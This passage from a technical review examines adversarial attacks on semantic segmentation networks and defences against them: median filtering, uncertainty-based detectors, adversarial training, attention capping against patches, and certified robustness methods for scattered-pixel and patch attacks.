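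An attacker who knows about the filter can still use scattered pixels. Altering one pixel can move the median by one place in the order, but only in one direction, by taking a value from below the median to above it or the reverse. So the filter turns large changes to 5% of the pixels into small changes to as many as 37%. If one place in the order is worth 4 levels on average, as it might be in foliage, and the available direction helps the attacker half the time, the effect would resemble a full-image attack with a magnitude of about 0.7. On an ordinary Pascal VOC network, Croce and colleagues' full-image attack left only 31% of the pixels correct at ε = 0.5. The scattered attack would probably do less damage, because one altered pixel can shift up to nine medians and can't raise some while lowering others. On smooth road or sky, it would have almost no effect.

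To test this attacker, the attack has to include the median filter at every step, not just apply it to the finished image. The median makes gradients less useful because it passes them only to the pixel that currently holds the middle value. All other pixels get a gradient of zero, even if moving them past the median would help the attack. A common workaround is to apply the real median when computing the labels but treat it as a plain average when computing the gradient. A decision-based attack such as SegPAR avoids this problem because it needs no gradient.

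The filter also removes fine detail from clean images. A distant pole one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a window, so it disappears. The tester should report mIoU on filtered clean images along with the result under attack.

All these figures for the median filter are calculated, not measured. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, list other filters that researchers have tried on segmentation, including rebuilding the image by quilting, averaging areas that look alike, and using a network trained to remove noise. They warn that researchers have mostly tested such defences against only one type of attack, so a good result may not carry over to a new one. Arnab and colleagues also studied input transformations, and found that smoothing the network's output with a conditional random field improved both clean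 accuracy and resistance to untargeted attacks. Those attacks altered the whole image, however, and smoothing labels can't repair an error that covers a large region.

### Detecting attacks from the network's uncertainty

Maag and Fischer propose a detector that uses only the segmentation network's output and leaves the network unchanged. For every pixel, it computes three measures of uncertainty: the entropy, the total probability of all classes other than the predicted one, and a measure based on the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. It then averages these measures and the probability of each class over the image. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, this gives 22 numbers per image.

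A simple classifier then decides whether the image is clean. One version only compares the mean entropy with a threshold, and two others learn what clean images look like and flag outliers. A fourth is a logistic regression trained on clean images and one weak attack, targeted I-FGSM with ε = 2. Maag and Fischer tested it on other attacks.

Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, extended the tests to five networks, including the transformers SETR and SegFormer. They also added a small convolutional network that takes the whole entropy map as input instead of averages. They report an average optimal detection accuracy of 89.36% over all attacks and networks, where "optimal" means the accuracy at the best of the 40 thresholds they tried. In practice, an operator has to fix the threshold before knowing the attack,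 so accuracy would probably be lower.

Both studies also measure how many attacks the detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of clean images. At that rate, a camera taking ten pictures a second would raise a false alarm about every two seconds.

The 2024 study tested FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, ALMA prox and three attacks that aim for a chosen label map or delete a class. It did not test a random-subset attack, and it mentions patches only as background. Its most relevant result is that the detectors did poorly on untargeted I-FGSM, the method that Maag and Fischer used for their random subset. Under this attack, the network often predicted only a few classes, in large regions and with high confidence, so there was little uncertainty to reveal the attack. In the 2023 study, the mean entropy of such images could even fall below that of clean ones, so a detector that looks only for high entropy would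 miss them.

A random-subset attack may leave more labels moderately uncertain, because it is weaker and the confidence-masked loss ignores a wrong label while that label's probability is at least 75%. This might make the attack easier to detect, or it might bring the average back to its clean value.

The 2023 study tested the patch by Nesti and colleagues, with its default settings, on BiSeNet and DDRNet. The detection scores appear only in charts, but Maag and Fischer write that detection was weaker on one network, which they attribute to the patch doing less damage there. They call the two networks DeepLabv3+ and HRNet in this passage, but according to their description of the set-up, those networks only supplied the detectors' training data, and the patches attacked DDRNet and BiSeNet. If the set-up description is correct, the patch's APSR was 36.11 points higher on BiSeNet than on DDRNet.

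That gap supports the suggestion that scattered pixels beat the patch at a smaller ε on DDRNet in Maag and Fischer's subset experiment because the patch was weaker on that network. BiSeNet scored 70.3% mIoU on clean images in the detection study and 74.4% in the subset experiment, so the two experiments may not have used identical networks.

Maag and Fischer also describe an earlier detector, which runs the network on overlapping crops of the image and checks whether the predictions agree. It has been tested only against attacks that try to produce a chosen label map. It might detect a patch better than scattered pixels, since a patch can fall inside one crop and outside another, while scattered pixels fall in both. Nakka and Salzmann tested their own detector against the full-image attacks described earlier.

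An attacker who knows the method is a harder test. Both studies assume that the detector stays secret, but Maag and Fischer published their code, so an attacker could train a similar one. The simplest evasion adds a penalty to the attack's loss:

L⁰(x, y) − μ · (Ē(x) − Ē₀)²

Here Ē is the mean entropy of the attacked image, Ē₀ is that of the clean image, and μ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. The same method works for all 22 averages. Averages contain no information about position, so flipping a label map and its probabilities upside down leaves them all unchanged, even though the road is now where the sky was. The version that uses the whole entropy map is harder to fool this way.

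A test of a defence against scattered changes should include unoptimised noise on the same masks as the attack. A detector that flags every image with a few thousand faulty pixels may be useful as a camera check, but it doesn't distinguish attacks from other pixel errors.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the right labels anyway. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* gives the usual goal:

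min_θ (1/n) · Σᵢ [ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · max_δ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

θ stands for the network's weights, n for the number of training images and λ for the weight of attacked images relative to clean ones. The inner maximum is the attack. Nobody can compute it exactly, so each training step approximates it with a few attack steps, typically three or seven, and then adjusts the weights to lower the total loss.

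Much recent work tries to improve the inner attack. RP-PGD, from 2025, emphasises regions and object boundaries. EroSeg, the 2026 method, starts with correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 80%. The limit rises to 91% after one step and 98% after three, so the attack gradually moves on to more stable pixels. EroSeg also gives the foreground more weight than the background. The table shows the mIoU of DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes after training with these attacks.

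| Attack used in training | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 52.6% | 28.5% | 19.2% |
| EroSeg, 3 steps | 53.4% | 30.5% | 21.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 46.7% | 30.6% | 21.9% |
| RP-PGD, 7 steps | 50.5% | 32.8% | 24.6% |
| EroSeg, 7 steps | 50.9% | 33.1% | 25.4% |

Training against attacks helps a great deal but lowers scores on clean images by 7 to 13 points. The choice of training attack makes little difference. Every trained network loses another 8 to 10 points when the test attack runs for 20 steps instead of 10, so even 20 steps may not show the worst case. All the tests used full-image attacks with ε = 8, and none used patches or scattered pixels.

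Training a network this way gives no reason to expect it to respond to a large change just as it does to many small ones. The linear rule for budgets depends on that assumption. Under the rule, the network should resist changes to a random subset of pixels quite well, because an attack with p = 5% and ε = 32 corresponds to a full-image magnitude of only 1.6, well below the 8 used in training.

A simple first-layer filter that subtracts the average of the eight neighbours from the central pixel responds to isolated spots. A full-image attack with ε = 8 can shift this filter's output by at most 16, by raising the centre by 8 and lowering all the neighbours by 8. Raising only the central pixel by 32 shifts the output by 32, and changing it from black to white shifts the output by 255. The later layers were not exposed to shifts that large during training. They might still handle them, but the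 training objective doesn't require it.

SegPAR, described earlier, still considerably degraded the output of networks trained this way. A more direct defence would use the random-subset attack for the inner maximisation, with a new mask for each image. The tester should then use masks not used in training, and also try patches, in case the network has learned to ignore only isolated altered pixels.

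Patch attacks provide some evidence on whether protection against one kind of attack carries over to another. In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked Cityscapes networks with an untargeted patch of 100 by 100 pixels. Training with DDCAT, which was designed for full-image attacks, raised the mIoU under attack by 9 to 13 points on four networks, for instance from 23.6% to 32.9% on SegFormer. The protection carried over in part if the training images had small changes everywhere, but the description of the comparison leaves unclear whether they had those or patches.

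### Limiting how much attention a patch can attract

Yuan and colleagues' main proposal is a change to the attention modules. They first compared three networks, each attacked with a 150 by 150 pixel patch in a corner of the image. The attacker wanted the network to replace every class with one not in the scene. The mIoU between the prediction and the attacker's target was 6% for a network without attention, 29% for one with attention within local windows, and 75% for one with attention across the whole image. The networks differ in other ways, but in a second set, two networks without attention scored 7% and 10%, and a convolutional network with one global attention module scored 40%. These results are stronger evidence than Nakka and Salzmann's results for DANet that attention makes a network more vulnerable.

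In an attention module, a matrix M holds the weights: Mᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to the features at position j, and each row adds up to 1. The module computes these weights from raw scores A with the softmax function, so an attacker who can make one score very large can push its weight close to 1. Yuan and colleagues squeeze the scores into a fixed range first:

A′ = ½ · (A / (1 + |A|) + 1) · log((N − 1) · T / (1 − T))

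N is the number of positions in this formula, and T is the largest weight allowed. The term A / (1 + |A|) always lies between −1 and 1, so A′ lies between 0 and the logarithm. In the worst case, one score is at the top of the range and all the others are at 0. After the softmax, the largest weight is then

((N − 1) · T / (1 − T)) / ((N − 1) · T / (1 − T) + (N − 1)) = T

They chose T = 0.3. They also set half the weights to zero at random, during use as well as training, so that the module sometimes ignores the patch altogether.

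With SegFormer on the ADE20K dataset, the match with the attacker's target fell from 49% to 34%, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same. Nearly all the gain came from the cap on the weights, since random dropping alone lowered the match only to 47%. In the targeted attack on ADE20K, the share of correct labels outside the patch rose only from 8% to 14%. In the untargeted Cityscapes test, SegFormer's mIoU under attack rose from 23.6% to 32.7%, still well below its 78% on clean images.

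Yuan and colleagues tested the defence against ten patch attacks, including two they designed to get around it. The defended networks did better than the originals in every case, although AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks, still reached a 39% match on SegFormer.

The cap applies to each position separately, but a patch can cover several. Suppose a module divides a 1024 by 512 image into 512 positions of 32 by 32 pixels. A patch 162 pixels wide then covers about 25 of them. With T = 0.3, each position can have at most 30% of the weight, but if all 25 have the highest possible score and the others the lowest, the 25 together have 92%.

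The cap helps even less against scattered pixels. At p = 5%, each of the 512 positions contains about 51 altered pixels, so all the weight goes to altered positions whatever the cap. Randomly dropping weights doesn't help either, because the remaining positions are just as altered. The cap could still stop the attacker from amplifying the few positions where the changes work best.

Global attention may even be an advantage against scattered pixels. Yuan and colleagues cite a study of classifiers under full-image attacks in which local attention made the network less robust than global attention did. Their own result for patches was the opposite. They suggest that a classifier with global attention can use information from other regions to compensate for a disrupted one. Scattered changes reach every region, as full-image changes do. On Cityscapes, Maag and colleagues found that transformers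 often resisted full-image attacks better than convolutional networks did, and SegPAR's scattered changes also did less damage to the transformers. The cap could therefore make the network less robust to scattered changes, so a tester should run the random-subset attack with and without it.

### A guarantee for any small set of pixels

Attacks can expose a defence's failures, but only a proof can show that no attack within a budget will succeed. Levine and Feizi (2019) give such a proof for image classifiers under ℓ0 budgets in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Their method classifies an image many times, each time using a small random sample of its pixels with the rest blanked out, and outputs the most common class.

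The proof works by counting. If an image has N pixels, of which the attacker alters a, there are C(N, s) ways to keep s pixels and C(N − a, s) ways to keep s pixels that are all unaltered, where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from N. The chance that a sample misses every altered pixel is therefore

P(miss) = C(N − a, s) / C(N, s) ≈ (1 − a/N)ˢ

The approximation holds when s is small compared with N. A sample that misses every altered pixel is identical before and after the attack, so it gets the same label. The attack can therefore change at most a fraction 1 − P(miss) of the votes. If the winning class has more than ½ + (1 − P(miss)) of the votes on the clean image, it keeps its majority whatever the attacker does.

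Suppose a classifier keeps 1% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image and the attacker alters 16. The chance that the kept pixels include none of those 16 is 85%, so a class that wins more than 65% of the votes is safe. Levine and Feizi report a median guarantee of 16 pixels on ImageNet, compared with 1 for a concurrent method that adds random noise instead of blanking pixels. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the median guarantee was 8 pixels, but the classifier typically withstood attacks that changed 31, so the guarantee was conservative. These attacks used sparse changes, so this is the only defence here tested directly against an attack of that kind, though only for classification.

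The same argument would apply to segmentation, with a separate vote for each label, but the attack's pixel budget is the obstacle. The next table shows how many pixels of a 1024 by 512 image the network could keep and still have a 50% or 90% chance that none of them had been altered.

| p | Altered pixels | Kept pixels, 50% chance of missing all | Kept pixels, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 52 | about 6,900 | about 1,060 |
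| 0.1% | 524 | about 690 | about 105 |
| 1% | 5,243 | 68 | 10 |
| 5% | 26,214 | 13 | 2 |

At p = 5%, the network would have to segment a street scene from 13 pixels or fewer. With 13, a label would need 98.7% of the votes to be safe. Randomised ablation can therefore offer a useful guarantee against perhaps a few dozen altered pixels, but not against the thousands in Maag and Fischer's experiment.

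The defender samples pixels at random, so the chance that a sample contains no altered pixels depends only on how many were altered, not on whether the attacker chose them at random. The guarantee therefore also covers a patch with the same number of pixels, although methods designed for patches can do much better.

### Why a guarantee against one patch doesn't cover scattered pixels

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, introduced demasked smoothing, which works with any segmentation network without retraining. It masks part of the image, uses a second network to fill in the hidden part from what remains visible, and segments the reconstructed image. It repeats this with different masks.

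A square patch covering 1% of a 1024 by 512 image is about 72 pixels wide. If square masks 144 pixels wide start every 72 pixels in each direction, at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The network's prediction for that masked version is the same as it would have been without the attack. Suppose a pixel in the clean image gets the same label in the original and in every masked version. A patch can't change this label unnoticed, because the version that hides the patch would still give the old label, and the disagreement would raise an alarm. To recover the correct label as well, the defender needs masks that hide the whole patch in most versions, so that a majority vote still works.

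On ADE20K, Yatsura and colleagues could guarantee an average of 63% of the labels when detecting a patch covering 1% of the image, and 46% when recovering the correct labels despite a patch covering 0.5%.

Both arguments hold only if the attacker's pixels are close together. Two altered pixels in opposite corners break them, because no single mask covers both. With 1% of the pixels scattered at random, a mask of 144 by 144 pixels hides about 207 altered pixels and leaves more than 5,000 visible. Every version then contains altered pixels, so the proof, which relies on a clean version, does not apply.

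A square patch 72 pixels wide has 420,273 possible positions in the image, so a defence can cover them all with a modest set of masks. But the number of ways to scatter the same number of pixels has more than 12,000 digits. The labels could still survive a scattered attack, but the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

### Many labels from one altered image

A separate guarantee for each label is often too pessimistic, because an attacker has to produce all the errors with one altered image. Checking each label separately for a permitted change that could flip it assumes, in effect, that the attacker can use a different image for each label.

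Suppose an attacker may alter ten pixels. Three labels are far apart, and the attacker can flip each one only by placing all ten changes near it. None of the three is safe when checked alone, but the attacker can flip only one of them in any one image, so at least two stay unchanged. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, call this kind of result a collective guarantee. An earlier method worked only for networks in which each label depends on a small receptive field, but theirs works for any network.

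Like randomised ablation, their method takes a vote over many randomly disturbed copies of the image, but it varies the strength of the disturbance by how much each region matters for the labels in question. On segmentation, it gave higher accuracy and stronger guarantees than earlier methods.

A collective guarantee helps most when the attacker has a limited budget to divide across the image, such as ten pixels to place anywhere. In a random-subset attack with a fixed mask and a limit ε on the change to each colour value, changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much another can change, so the attacker can target every region at once. Conflicts remain only between labels that depend on the same altered pixels, so a collective guarantee would probably help less.

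### A statistical check on random pixels

The closest match to altering random pixels comes from work on verification. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) darkened randomly chosen pixels and calculated which labels would stay the same. They tested BiSeNet on street scenes from CamVid and two other networks on medical images. They chose only from pixels with values above 150 in every colour channel, so the altered pixels in a street scene would cluster in areas such as bright sky.

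For a 720 by 960 pixel CamVid image, they give the number of altered pixels as 6,192 for 1% of the image and 41,472 for 6%. The first number must be a typo for 6,912, since the image has 691,200 pixels. The second number confirms this, since it is exactly 6 × 6,912, and the counts for the two medical datasets also have a ratio of 6.

The size of the change is less clear. The captions give a perturbation level of e = 5/255, which suggests each colour value falls by up to 5 levels. But Hashemi and colleagues don't define e, and they describe the strongest change as darkening to zero. If e instead means the pixels end up between 0 and 5, each value falls by at least 145 levels. By the linear rule, 1% of the pixels would then correspond to a full-image magnitude of about 1.5 instead of 0.05. Anyone repeating the test should take the definition from their public code.

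Their guarantee is statistical. They draw 8,000 random combinations of darkening for the chosen pixels, run the network on each, and set bounds on its raw scores so that only one of the 8,000 falls outside. If 0.1% or more of all combinations fell outside the bounds, at least eight of the 8,000 would be expected to, and the chance of seeing at most one would be no more than about 0.3%. This gives 99.7% confidence that at least 99.9% of random combinations stay within the bounds. A label counts as robust if the original class has the highest score everywhere within them. The calculation took about 18 minutes per image on BiSeNet.

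The guarantee from Hashemi and colleagues covers changes drawn at random, but an attacker computes the changes. Altering 6,912 pixels means altering 20,736 colour values, and the effects of random changes to that many values mostly cancel out. If all gradients had the same size, a typical random combination would move the loss from its average by about 0.4% of what the best combination could achieve, and the most extreme of 8,000 would reach only about 1.5%. A masked I-FGSM attack on the same pixels could therefore flip labels that Hashemi and colleagues count as robust without contradicting their guarantee.

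SegCertify, an earlier method used for comparison, adds random noise to many copies of a Cityscapes image and takes a vote on each pixel's label. It then guarantees the result against every change up to a certain Euclidean length. With the strongest noise in the comparison, it could not guarantee 39% of the labels, and an improved version could not guarantee 28%. For changes of the same length, the statistical method left only 0.08% of the labels undecided, but its guarantee is much easier to meet because it doesn't have to cover the worst change.

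The guaranteed length was 0.82, on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1. That allows about 14 pixels to change by 32 levels in all three channels, but doesn't allow even one pixel to change from black to white. The statistical check fits random sensor faults best, provided that the samples include the extreme values that faulty pixels take.
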